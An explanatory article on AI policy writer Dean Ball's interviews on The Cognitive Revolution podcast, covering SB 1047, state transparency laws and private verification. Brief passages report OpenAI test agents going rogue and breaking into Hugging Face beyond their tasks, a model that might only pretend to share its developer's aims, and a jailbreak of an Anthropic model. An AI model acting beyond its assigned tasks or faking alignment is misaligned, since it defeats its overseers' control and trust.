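# Dean W. Ball's interviews on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, 2024 to 2026

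## Who Dean Ball is and when he appeared on the podcast

Dean Woodley Ball is an American writer on AI policy. He started the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* in January 2024, spent four months of 2025 as an adviser in the White House, and has led a small policy team at OpenAI since July 2026. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI interview podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, first had Ball on as a guest in early 2024, when Ball had just begun writing about AI policy full time. Over the next two and a half years they argued, sometimes with other guests, about what governments should do about the most powerful AI systems. Ball's position changed a good deal in that time, so the date of each statement matters.

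Much of the argument concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which usually cost a great deal to train. The models that count as frontier change quickly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, from June 2026, Ball recalled that only a year earlier the best model had been OpenAI's o3. *Model-based regulation* means rules on building or releasing a model, such as a duty to test it for dangerous abilities before release. The alternative is to regulate what people do with AI, as Illinois does with its ban on AI mental-health services. SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, was model-based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Ball's criticism of it first brought him wide attention. *Federal preemption* means that a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Without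 it, each state can write its own AI rules, and a developer must obey the rules of every state whose laws apply to it.

### Ball's career before OpenAI

Ball worked on state and local government policy before turning to AI. He spent about ten years at think tanks, including as senior program manager for the Hoover Institution's State and Local Governance Initiative, according to Foresight Institute's *Humanity's Next Leap*. The *Biography* page on his website lists public finance, urban infrastructure and prisoner re-entry among his past subjects. He then quit his job to write about AI.

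Around that time he sent Labenz a message on Twitter about what looked like a contradiction at OpenAI. The company planned to rely on automated researchers to make its AI safe, while its own risk framework flagged the autonomy of models as a leading source of catastrophic risk. Labenz, who tells the story in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, thought it a good question and became an early subscriber. (Ball now works on a version of that question from the inside.)

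By the spring of 2024 Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank affiliated with George Mason University. After Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, Ball published a piece on what the new administration should do about AI. People about to join the government contacted him, and he was soon talking to Michael Kratsios, the incoming director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The offer came easily, but fitting Ball into an office with a tiny budget fixed by Congress took months. The day he learned he had the job turned out to be his last at Mercatus, and he started the following Monday.

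At OSTP he was senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology, and the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI strategy. He left in August 2025 to become a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and revived the newsletter he had published weekly before he entered government. He also took on other roles, including a fellowship at the Heritage Foundation, a lectureship at Yale Law School and an advisory role at METR, a group that tests frontier models.

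### The appearances

Labenz correctly introduced the August 2025 interview as Ball's fifth appearance. The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* (2024) is easy to miss in that count. It paired Ball with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worries much more than Ball does about losing control of AI. The two discussed four requirements they wanted to place on frontier developers.

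| Date | Subject | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Neurotechnology | None |
| About May 2024 | SB 1047, while legislators were still amending it | Nathan Calvin, Steve Newman |
| 24 August 2024 | SB 1047 in its later, amended form | Nathan Calvin, Steve Newman |
| 12 November 2024 | Transparency and whistleblower protection at AI labs | Daniel Kokotajlo |
| 13 August 2025 | Four months at the White House and the AI Action Plan | None |
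| 10 December 2025 | Whether to ban superintelligence (a debate from another podcast) | Max Tegmark; Liron Shapira as host |
| 19 December 2025 | Year-end live show: AI politics, preemption, coding agents | Alex Bores and Peter Wildeford, in separate segments |
| 20 June 2026 | The move to OpenAI, and federal policy since the Action Plan | None |

In the first episode, unlike the later ones, Ball and Labenz mostly discussed reading and stimulating the brain, with technologies ranging from EEG caps and ultrasound to Neuralink's implants. They also discussed whether neural networks could learn a common representation of different people's brain signals. Policy came up only near the end. By August 2025, Ball was listing this episode among those that contained plenty he would happily discard.

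Ball appeared opposite Calvin in both SB 1047 episodes, *Emergency Pod* and *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Calvin's organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill. Newman, a software entrepreneur whose company's product became Google Docs, joined both episodes. They are the closest thing on the show to a formal debate between Ball and a policy opponent, apart from *Superintelligence* (2025), which Labenz did not conduct but republished from Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*. Ball had only a short segment in *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show* (2025). The June 2026 interview appears to be his latest on the show.

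Labenz is a sympathetic interviewer. He founded the company Waymark and served on the GPT-4 red team, which tested OpenAI's model for dangers before its release, according to AI:AM, a live show he co-hosts. The show's website describes him as leaning toward a focus on safety and the risks of rapid gains in capability. He has long considered himself a libertarian and did not vote for Trump, but he called Ball perhaps the best person the administration could plausibly have picked. He does push back, as in June 2026, when he told Ball that the race between companies toward recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI in a repeating cycle, was probably the most objectionable thing happening in the field. Still, the conversations with Calvin or Tegmark are better for listeners who want to hear Ball under sustained pressure.

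The show also has commercial ties. By June 2026 its podcast network belonged to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On the December 2025 live show, Bores, a New York legislator, named that firm and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman among the funders of a political group spending money to defeat him because he wanted to regulate AI. The June 2026 episode carried an advertisement for Claude, the main product of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

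Quotations from the show need care because software produced the transcripts. The Cognitive Revolution warns on the June 2026 page that wording and speaker names may be wrong, and some errors are obvious. The Mercatus Center appears as the "Mercado Center" and Bores as "Boris", and the live show's transcript identifies speakers only by number. In the June 2026 transcript, Ball dates the o3 model to "June 2019" when he plainly means 2025. A less obvious mistake, such as a dropped "not", could reverse a sentence's meaning.

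### Why Ball left the White House, and the letter

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025 that he had left government after four months for several reasons. His wife was expecting their first child, and he had learned of the pregnancy the night before he started the job. He thought he was good at drafting a strategy but only adequate at getting federal agencies to carry it out, which was the work that remained. He also said that he changes his mind often ("Everything I say is provisional"), while federal policy is hard to change once set.

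Ball also missed having readers argue with him. Although the Action Plan had drawn some 10,000 public submissions, he could no longer publish a half-formed idea every week and see how people responded. When a government does that, companies panic, members of Congress react, and rival officials leak the draft to kill it.

Ball insisted that nobody had forced him out and that he had no policy quarrel with the administration. Ten months later he said that while in office he had disagreed with parts of its handling of science funding and high-skilled immigration, but that these were outside the work he was hired for and he did not consider them grounds to resign. The two accounts are compatible. Still, Ball believes a White House staffer's job is to carry out the president's objectives, so he may have had private reservations that he was not yet sharing in the August 2025 interview.

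Before he took the White House job, Ball wrote a letter to himself. He knew that power can corrupt, and he wanted a record of what he believed, why he believed it, and which events ought to make him quit. In August 2025 he described the danger mainly as drift, in which an official slowly comes to follow the logic of the institution instead of the facts outside it. He compared the official's position to living in a glass cube with the whole world shouting in. In the June 2026 interview he said more about what the letter contained. He had expected to know better than most officials how to assert power over AI companies, and had expected that doing so would help his career and be rewarded by his employer. In the letter he told himself to resist. One of the red flags he had listed later occurred, when the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Ball said he would have resigned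 over it without difficulty had he still been at the White House.

The letter is private, so Ball's word is the only direct evidence for any of this. But Labenz knew about the letter by August 2025, well before the dispute over Anthropic. Ball's sharp public criticism of the administration afterwards is also consistent with his account. He says some people in the administration now hate him for it, while others are close friends he talks to almost daily.

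### The terms of the OpenAI job

Ball announced in *That Untravell'd World* on 18 June 2026 that he would join OpenAI on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures, reporting to chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. He would stay at the Foundation for American Innovation as a nonresident senior fellow. The new team's subjects include catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement and the effect of AI on jobs.

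His main reason, he told The Cognitive Revolution two days later, was that he had worked out all he could from the outside. He sees the frontier lab as a new center of economic and political power and compares it to the early financial industry of the Dutch Republic and Britain, where derivatives traders needed common rules long before any state could write them. He expects AI companies and private bodies to develop many of their own rules in the same way. The White House had not been a good place to think about this, and when he left, he told Labenz that he knew little more about what went on inside the labs than Labenz did.

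He also had a more practical reason. Government rules on AI generally take effect when a company releases a model to the public. Ball expects many of the important decisions to come earlier, during *internal deployment*, when a developer uses a new model inside the company, possibly to help build the next one. Someone who wants to influence those decisions has to work at the company. This is a fair argument for joining a frontier lab, but it doesn't explain why he chose OpenAI. Ball told Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that many of the key recent breakthroughs had come from OpenAI and that its concentration of talent was tremendous. OpenAI had also approached him.

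Ball's team is to look six to twelve months ahead, spend much of its time with technical staff, and advise on what OpenAI's policy should be. Lobbying is a separate job, handled by the Global Affairs team under Chris Lehane. Ball also said he would sit on an internal body called the MAC (he could not remember whether the C stood for council or committee), where researchers, Global Affairs staff and others decide policy questions and some matters of internal governance. That gives him some formal say, though it is hard to judge from outside how much.

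Ball made it a condition that he could keep publishing without editorial review by OpenAI and could disagree with the company in public without fear for his job. OpenAI did not ask to review the podcast episode, and Labenz released it without showing it to the company. But Ball acknowledged that people who work at a lab communicate differently. He said others outside would need to keep making the case against government control of frontier AI, because his own voice would no longer sound the same. He spoke before his first day and with no inside knowledge, so his remarks about OpenAI's tolerance for dissent were predictions.

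Asked what would make him resign, Ball said he might leave if OpenAI gave up too much of its independence to the government to keep business flowing, or if his team turned out to be for show, writing thoughtful papers that changed nothing. Neither answer covers the case that worries many of OpenAI's critics, in which the company trains or releases a model that Ball himself thinks unsafe. He had not yet written a second letter to himself but felt that he should, since he thought this job more important than the last. The first letter's message was not to dominate the labs while he worked at the White House, and the new one would be nearly the reverse, a reminder not to let the government dominate them. Both reflect his worry about a state that monopolizes frontier AI.

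### Public statements since July 2026

Ball has kept writing, partly on OpenAI's website. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched the team's blog on 20 August and notes that posts represent their authors and not the company. In it, Ball ranks concentration of power as the largest long-run AI risk. He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them and workers to pay taxes, and that this need gave ordinary people influence. A state with autonomous weapons and revenue from data centers might need neither, and people could lose that influence even if they still voted. But Ball also thinks power can be spread too widely, because a world where any individual can easily harm millions is badly balanced too. He wants collective action on a small set of serious risks, kept as narrow as possible.

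The same post cites the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as proof that AI agents can act beyond their assigned tasks in ways their "operators" did not foresee. The operator was OpenAI, which Ball does not name in that passage. Hundreds of its test agents went rogue that July, as The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) noted in its report on a lecture Ball gave in October. Most of Ball's readers would have known which company he meant, but leaving out its name is the kind of softening he had warned Labenz about.

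In September he told an interviewer that race was the wrong way to think about AI (Berruezo, 2026, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*). This was an odd remark from the drafter of a strategy that Labenz had described as framed around beating China. The October lecture, at Harvard, criticized the whole AI industry. Ball said the industry has largely accepted a future in which machines surpass human intelligence and increasingly run companies and governments. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged the audience to reject it. He said people in the industry go along with it because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, again noting that the views were his own.

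## The 2024 debates on California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Ball published an article criticizing the bill the day after its text came out, and believes he was its first public critic. The state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to Tech Policy Press, at about the time of Ball's first debate with Nathan Calvin. The main fight over the bill came that summer, and by the second debate in late August, legislators had rewritten so much of it that Ball and Calvin were debating a rather different bill.

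### The bill in May

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), went through many versions. The 16 April version, which legislators amended again two weeks later, covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as well as models that would probably perform as well as a 2024 model trained at that scale. In May, Labenz estimated that Meta's largest Llama 3 model, still in training, would need about 4 × 10^25 operations at a retail cost of some $200 million. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $500 million.

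The bill's sponsors were worried about what they called hazardous capabilities. A model had a hazardous capability if it could help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model also qualified if it could do the same amount of damage on its own, through actions that would be criminal for a person. In each case, the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model.

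A developer could claim an exemption if it could reasonably rule out such capabilities. Otherwise it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. It also had to test the finished model and put safeguards in place before release. It was responsible even for copies that other people had modified, however extensively. A senior officer had to certify compliance each year, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division funded by fees on developers.

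### What changed by August

| | Version of 16 April | Version passed in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Modified copies | The original developer's responsibility, without limit | A fine-tuner takes over at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
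| Safety plan | Goes to the state | Developer publishes it, with redactions |
| Outside checks | Optional accreditation scheme | Yearly independent audit from 2026 |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models, within an existing agency |

*Reasonable care*, the ordinary negligence standard, means taking the precautions a sensible person or company would take against foreseeable harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that Californians already owed one another "ordinary care" under the state's civil code. The change mattered because a developer can take every sensible precaution and still be unable to assure anyone of the result.

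The dollar test, which was in the bill by July according to the law firm Orrick (2024), addressed one of Ball's complaints. He had said in May that because computing gets cheaper, a rule aimed at giant companies would reach small ones within five years. Under the new test, a company that trained a model for $20 million would be exempt no matter how many operations the training used. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in his *Guide to SB 1047* that only another law could remove this protection.

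In August, Labenz wrongly told listeners that the board was now "entirely removed". The Frontier Model Division was gone, but the bill that the California Legislature passed days later included a nine-member board with power to approve regulations and guidance. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could also reset the computing thresholds by regulation. Ball had claimed in May that the division had this power, and Calvin had correctly replied that it could only issue guidance. The final bill was closer to what Ball had feared, though the $100 million floor limited what the agency could do with this power.

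### Regulating models or uses

Ball began the May debate by arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing. The United States has no department of electricity that polices what people do with it, and no department of computers. He wanted existing agencies to deal with AI within their own fields, through "5,000,000 small things" instead of one large law. Calvin agreed that this was usually the right approach but said that some technologies are too dangerous for it. Governments control the people who enrich nuclear material, he said, instead of only waiting to punish terrorists who use plutonium. Ball replied that plutonium isn't a consumer product that he might use on his phone.

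Ball did accept some controls between building a model and misusing it, and gave DNA synthesis as an example. The Biden administration had just told federally funded researchers to use synthesis providers that check requested sequences against a database of known threats. Ball thought this an excellent rule, since a person who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to make it. He said controlling the model instead was "like regulating metallurgy rather than missiles". Calvin also liked the screening rule but doubted that society could adapt fast enough to rely on such measures alone. I find Ball's example persuasive for biology, but it doesn't help much with cyberattacks, which he put at the top of his own list of worries, because an attacker with a computer doesn't need to order anything from a laboratory.

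As a compromise, Labenz proposed banning the release of any model that could do certain listed things, and letting outside testers try to show that it could. Ball said this was the legal outcome he would most prefer, but that nobody yet knew how to write the list. A legislator would have to define a dangerous bacterium, and a developer would have to remove the ability to design one without damaging the rest of the model. He wanted scientific research first, then technical standards, then laws that refer to the standards. Calvin liked that order too, but feared that five years of preparation might be too long.

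By August, Ball accepted that the country would eventually need rules on models as well as on conduct and particular uses, such as medicine or banking. His objection was now mostly about cost and timing. Anyone can write software and release it without permission, and people harmed by its bugs rarely win in court. Ball credited much of the industry's success to this and thought even a mild exception would be a radical change.

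### The regulator and the $500 million threshold

In May, Ball compared the Frontier Model Division to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is also funded by fees from the companies it regulates. He argued that such a regulator may grow too close to the industry, and that legislators who stop worrying about AI can't easily shrink it because it is outside the yearly budget process. But under the April text, the division could spend its fees only after the legislature had appropriated the money, and the fees could not exceed its reasonable costs. Legislators could still have cut the division, though they would have had less reason to because it cost taxpayers nothing. Ball also said the division could set fines as high as it liked. In fact, a court would have set them, with a cap of 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later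 ones.

Calvin told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill was "not a licensing regime" and that the division had no power to make rules. He was right that developers would not need the state's permission to train or release a model. However, the April text required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which included the division's own guidance, and this came closer to rulemaking than Calvin suggested. The final version only required developers to consider the guidance, although the rules for auditors were binding.

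Ball said the amendments had considerably reduced his worries about the Government Operations Agency, which mostly handles internal services such as personnel and IT, but he still had doubts. He could imagine doctors, lawyers and teachers using the agency to keep AI out of their professions. He could also imagine the opposite problem, in which officials who knew far less than the companies wrote vague checklists, everyone ticked the boxes, and a real danger went unnoticed. Auditing rules might also demand records of how customers use a model, which developers of freely downloadable models don't have.

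The two sides also disagreed about whether $500 million was a high bar. Labenz thought most people would want the government to step in well before damage reached that level. Ball pointed out that "critical infrastructure" includes hospitals, banks and telecommunications, and guessed that knocking out a wastewater plant's computers for a couple of days might do $500 million of damage. He also cited an estimate that cybercrime cost the world $9 trillion in 2023. Labenz didn't believe it, since that would be nearly a tenth of the world's output, and Ball conceded that the figure might be wrong. His better point was that inflation would lower the bar over time. The final bill adjusted the amount for inflation and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

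### Who would be liable

In August, Ball's main practical fear was that criminals would use an AI model in a cyberattack and an ambitious California prosecutor would sue the developer to gain national attention. Investigators might learn which model the attackers used but not what they asked it or how much it helped. A judge would have to decide, on poor evidence, what it means for a model to "materially enable" an attack, and that one opinion could set the standard for the whole country. This is somewhat overstated, because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a developer that lost such a case would probably change its practices everywhere.

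Calvin answered that negligence law already works this way. He said judges have always decided what counts as reasonable care, and a company whose model contributed to a catastrophe could be sued with or without SB 1047. Ball objected that software licenses often waive liability and that courts have rarely held software makers responsible for negligence. Wiener had called the bill's liability profoundly narrower than existing law's, but Ball said nobody could know that, because courts might treat AI like other software, whereas the bill would make liability certain.

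Calvin had a good reply about the waivers. They bind only the people who agree to them, and a bank that loses money to hackers never signed the AI company's license. He also recalled the opioid lawsuits against Purdue Pharma, which had looked difficult until the harm became enormous. Ball fell back on a broader argument about what the law should be. Cyberattacks do billions of dollars of damage every year, software makers mostly don't pay for it, and he thought making them pay would be disastrous. Both men admitted some uncertainty about what the law already was, and Ball was right that a statute would settle part of that question in the plaintiff's favor.

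### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alpha spends $500 million and uses slightly more than 10^26 operations to train a model, then lets anyone download it. A second company, Beta, spends $5 million to *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on its own data. Criminals use Beta's version to attack hospital networks.

Beta has spent too little to count as a developer under the final bill, so Alpha would be responsible for the model. Luisa Rodriguez explained the rule this way when she interviewed Calvin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024. The bill's wording was less clear, because its definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That looks like a drafting mistake, and Alpha's lawyers would surely have pointed to it. The attorney general could have replied that Alpha had a duty to consider later modifications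 anyway, and that its original model had materially enabled the attack.

If Beta spent $12 million on fine-tuning, Alpha would still be responsible for the model under the bill's final text, although the show's summary implied that responsibility would pass to Beta. The final text also required at least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, which would have cost about $150 million at the prices Labenz estimated in May. Beta would become responsible only if computing became much cheaper, or if the state agency lowered the operations threshold in 2027 or later. Even then, Alpha might remain liable for its own carelessness in releasing the original. Labenz complained in August that the $10 million threshold was too high and unfair to Meta, which gives its models away. He seems to have missed that the operations requirement made the effective threshold much higher.

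Under the bill, only the attorney general could sue over the attack, while the hospitals would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The attorney general would have to prove that Alpha had caused damage by breaking one of its duties, for instance by failing to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For cyberattacks, critical harm meant mass casualties or $500 million of damage from an attack that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The court would consider how good Alpha's safety plan was, whether Alpha had followed it, how it compared with similar companies' plans, and how carefully Alpha had studied the risks. Alpha could therefore win even after a catastrophe. If it lost, it could owe damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of its computing costs, or $50 million.

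Ball's point about evidence applies most strongly to a case like this, because the attackers could run a downloaded model on their own machines and Alpha would have no record of what they had asked it.

### Whether to wait for more evidence

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution in August that the bill's drawbacks might be justified if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, was likely within five to ten years. He had not seen enough evidence that it was. He saw some merit in the investor Martin Casado's view that language models only fit curves to existing data, so progress will level off and the models will struggle with unfamiliar events, a problem self-driving cars had run into. But Ball said he was undecided, and that if AGI was coming within five years, SB 1047 would be far too little, and governing AGI would be a task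 comparable to writing the Constitution.

Calvin drew the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. He said that when a new virus appears, it makes sense to start developing a vaccine before anyone knows whether there will be a pandemic, but not to shut down society. Similarly, he thought publishing safety plans and protecting whistleblowers would be worthwhile under many forecasts. He added that if the severe harms never came, developers would not be liable for them. This doesn't quite answer Ball's concern about an ambitious prosecutor, who could bring a weak case over a smaller attack even if AI progress had stalled.

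Ball expected Congress to act once models began doing frightening things. Newman had stopped expecting this after COVID, when the country failed to invest in nasal vaccines and better monitoring even though another pandemic would cost vastly more. He feared that a few years of arguments over AI might produce the same policy fatigue just before the most serious danger arrived. Ball instead recalled that the government took over much of the economy within weeks during COVID. Both memories are accurate, but Newman's is more relevant to a bill meant to prevent a disaster, because the radical measures Ball recalled came after the disaster had begun.

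Calvin thought a late response would also be worse. He compared it to the Patriot Act, saying a small group of national security officials would make the decisions in secret, with little thought for the costs. SB 1047 had gone through months of public hearings, and strangers on Twitter had found mistakes that its drafters then fixed. He argued that people who wanted to protect open innovation should therefore prefer a modest law now. Ball agreed that the risk of a worse response later was the major trade-off of his approach.

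### Ball's concessions and the veto

Ball conceded much more in August. He called the bill "very much improved" and said that other California AI bills were worse. He admitted that his own side, the people who want faster technological progress, had no good plan for AGI, because releasing it openly and hoping that everyone's systems would keep one another in check could end in tyranny. When he suggested that Meta might withhold its models from California, Calvin pointed out that the bill would still apply because Meta has its headquarters there, and Ball said he had been "just transparently wrong". He also thought that a simplified federal version of SB 1047 could be enough for the next few years. By then, much of his opposition rested on the weak evidence for AGI and his belief that California shouldn't regulate for the whole country.

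Labenz said that he would sign the bill if he were governor. He thought it had become mainly a transparency measure, and that it was prudent to ask companies to disclose how they planned to handle unprecedented capabilities. Ball predicted that the legislature would pass the bill and that Governor Newsom would veto it. Calvin declined to give odds.

Ball was right on both counts. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, the Senate approved the final text the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical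 decisions or with sensitive data.

The first complaint implies that the law should cover more models, which Ball didn't want. The second resembles his preference for regulating uses. Newsom also rejected the case for waiting. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. Calvin, in a statement published by the California State Senate, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. Newsom announced the same day that he had enlisted AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). California passed a narrower transparency law the following year.

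## State AI laws, private auditors and federal preemption

Some of Ball's objections to SB 1047 would have applied to any California law on frontier models. He told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2024 that policymakers in Brussels and Sacramento had realized they could regulate technology for the entire West. SB 1047 would have covered a company in Austin if its model was available in California, even though Texans don't elect California's legislators. Ball thought Texas would refuse to be governed this way once it noticed, and he connected the problem to talk of a "national divorce". He also doubted that a state government could judge the bill's consequences for national security.

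Calvin replied that Congress can override a state law whenever it chooses, even without passing AI rules of its own. He saw advantages in federal legislation, but after a year working in the Senate, he didn't think it could keep up with exponential technology. Federal agencies couldn't easily fill the gap, because courts had become less willing to let them go beyond explicit statutory authority. Calvin was right about the law, but his answer offers less protection in practice, because a Congress that is too slow to write AI rules may also be too slow to override a bad state law.

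Ball had already asked Congress to act in June 2024, when he and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein published *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* in Lawfare. As the title indicates, they wanted to preempt state AI safety legislation, such as SB 1047, and not every state law that touches AI. Two years later, Ball was telling supporters of preemption nearly the opposite.

### The transparency proposals of November 2024

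Six weeks after the veto, Ball returned to the show with Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047. They had just published four proposals in Time magazine. Both feared that a few people might end up controlling extremely capable AI in secret. Ball also thought that nobody could yet write good detailed rules for the coming years, but that a law could keep outsiders better informed, which would lead companies to behave better.

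They wanted a developer to tell the public and the federal government when a model reached a new level of dangerous capability, without explaining how the company had built it. The developer would also publish its *model spec*, a document that sets out how a model should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. Kokotajlo worried that everyone might one day rely on AI systems with instructions known only to the few people who had written them.

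In another document, the *safety case*, a company would argue that a particular model won't cause the harms people fear. No official would have to approve it. Kokotajlo told The Cognitive Revolution that a single paragraph would have been enough for GPT-4, because it was too dumb to take over the world. A much more capable model might only be pretending to share its developer's aims, so the company would have to describe its experiments and let outside scientists criticize its reasoning. He had heard such arguments in OpenAI's cafeteria and thought the public deserved to hear them too.

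Ball considered the fourth proposal, whistleblower protection, essential because the proposals did not include government inspections. An employee who saw the company breaking its own safety plan could report it privately to a body such as the Justice Department or the federal AI Safety Institute, revealing trade secrets if necessary. The company could not sue over this, though Kokotajlo said it could still fire the employee. The protection would not cover giving trade secrets to the press. Kokotajlo thought even this limited protection would matter. He had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, at the risk of losing millions of dollars in equity, and said being legally in the clear had been important to him.

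Labenz pointed out that a company could get rid of likely whistleblowers in advance. Ball guessed that about 250 people really matter at these companies, and bet that many of them were honest and too valuable to lose. Labenz also said that the labs were telling their own staff less. Ball agreed, and hoped that published documents would partly compensate by drawing outside criticism. But employees can only report what they know about, so secrecy inside a lab weakens the one proposal meant to enforce the others.

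### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

By June 2026, legislators in three large states had passed laws along these lines. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the transparency language in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 was "remarkably similar", so these laws did not create a patchwork.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects certain employees who report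 catastrophic dangers, but it does not require companies to publish model specs. Unlike SB 1047, it does not make developers liable for a catastrophe itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. Unlike California's law, the act has no whistleblower section. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Ball said the bill's main addition was an audit requirement.

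Ball's claim is largely accurate for the main paperwork. A company could publish one safety framework for all three states. It would still have to report incidents to different agencies by different deadlines, but that is a modest burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The audits are a larger difference, since the company has to open its records to outsiders. The states also don't have to keep their laws similar, and any of the three legislatures could amend its own next year.

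Ball cited the AI industry's frequent support for these laws as a point in their favor. That support can also be a warning sign, because companies tend to support laws that require little beyond what they already do.

### Deepfakes, pricing and AI therapy

Ball was much less happy with state laws that get less attention. He said states now had hundreds of laws on deepfakes and other synthetic media, and he also mentioned laws on consumer protection and algorithmic pricing, in which software sets what customers pay. He thought such laws could be especially complicated for startups.

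Ball's most detailed complaint was about Illinois's law on AI therapy, which he described as protecting a licensed occupation from competition. He said a chatbot would break the law merely by asking how a user was doing, or by responding to someone who said they were sad and wanted help.

The law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025), doesn't clearly go that far. It forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law plainly covers a company that sells an "AI therapist", but probably not a chatbot that asks how someone is feeling, since it exempts peer support and also self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

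But Ball's worry has some basis in the law's text. The law defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, and it doesn't say whether a long, personal conversation with a general-purpose chatbot counts as self-help material. If a depressed user talked to ChatGPT every night for a month and felt better, a cautious lawyer could not promise OpenAI that it had complied with Illinois law. Ball overstated how easy it is to break the law, but he was right that a company would have trouble knowing what it allows.

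### How private verification would work

In the November 2024 episode, Labenz asked why outsiders shouldn't inspect the labs. Ball was open to this if the inspectors were private. His model was insurance, which merchants and financiers developed over centuries to deal with risks such as the loss of a cargo ship. He feared that government inspectors would make sure AI never said anything offensive but miss the ways it might kill people. Kokotajlo answered that he favored government oversight only for lack of better options.

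Ball set out his alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The bodies it describes are now usually called *independent verification organizations*, private expert groups that check whether a developer meets safety standards. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. A legislature sets the broad goals and authorizes a public body to license private verifiers.
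2. The verifiers write detailed technical standards and compete for developers' business.
3. A developer that chooses to take part submits to examination, and the verifier certifies it if it passes.
4. The certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceives the verifier.
5. The public body reviews the verifiers and can revoke the license of one that ignores violations.

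An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, followed much the same plan. The state attorney general would have designated the verifiers, and a certified developer would have had a defense against suits for injury or property damage.

One objection is that developers will shop for lenient auditors. A verifier that refuses to certify developers may lose their business, much as credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis had reason to please the banks whose securities they rated. Ball answers that the government can revoke a verifier's license. To do so in time, however, officials would have to recognize a bad technical audit, and Ball favors private verifiers largely because he doubts that officials have this expertise. In the SB 1047 debate, Calvin had defended state rules for auditors as a way to prevent a race to the bottom, while Ball had feared that the same rules could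 shut out openly released models. Any verification scheme has to settle how strict such rules should be, which private competition alone won't do.

Ball gave an example in June 2026, when a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards, in an Anthropic model alarmed the federal government. He said that all models have jailbreaks, and that an expert body could have examined this one and certified that it wasn't severe enough to justify drastic action. Such a certificate would help only if officials trusted the body.

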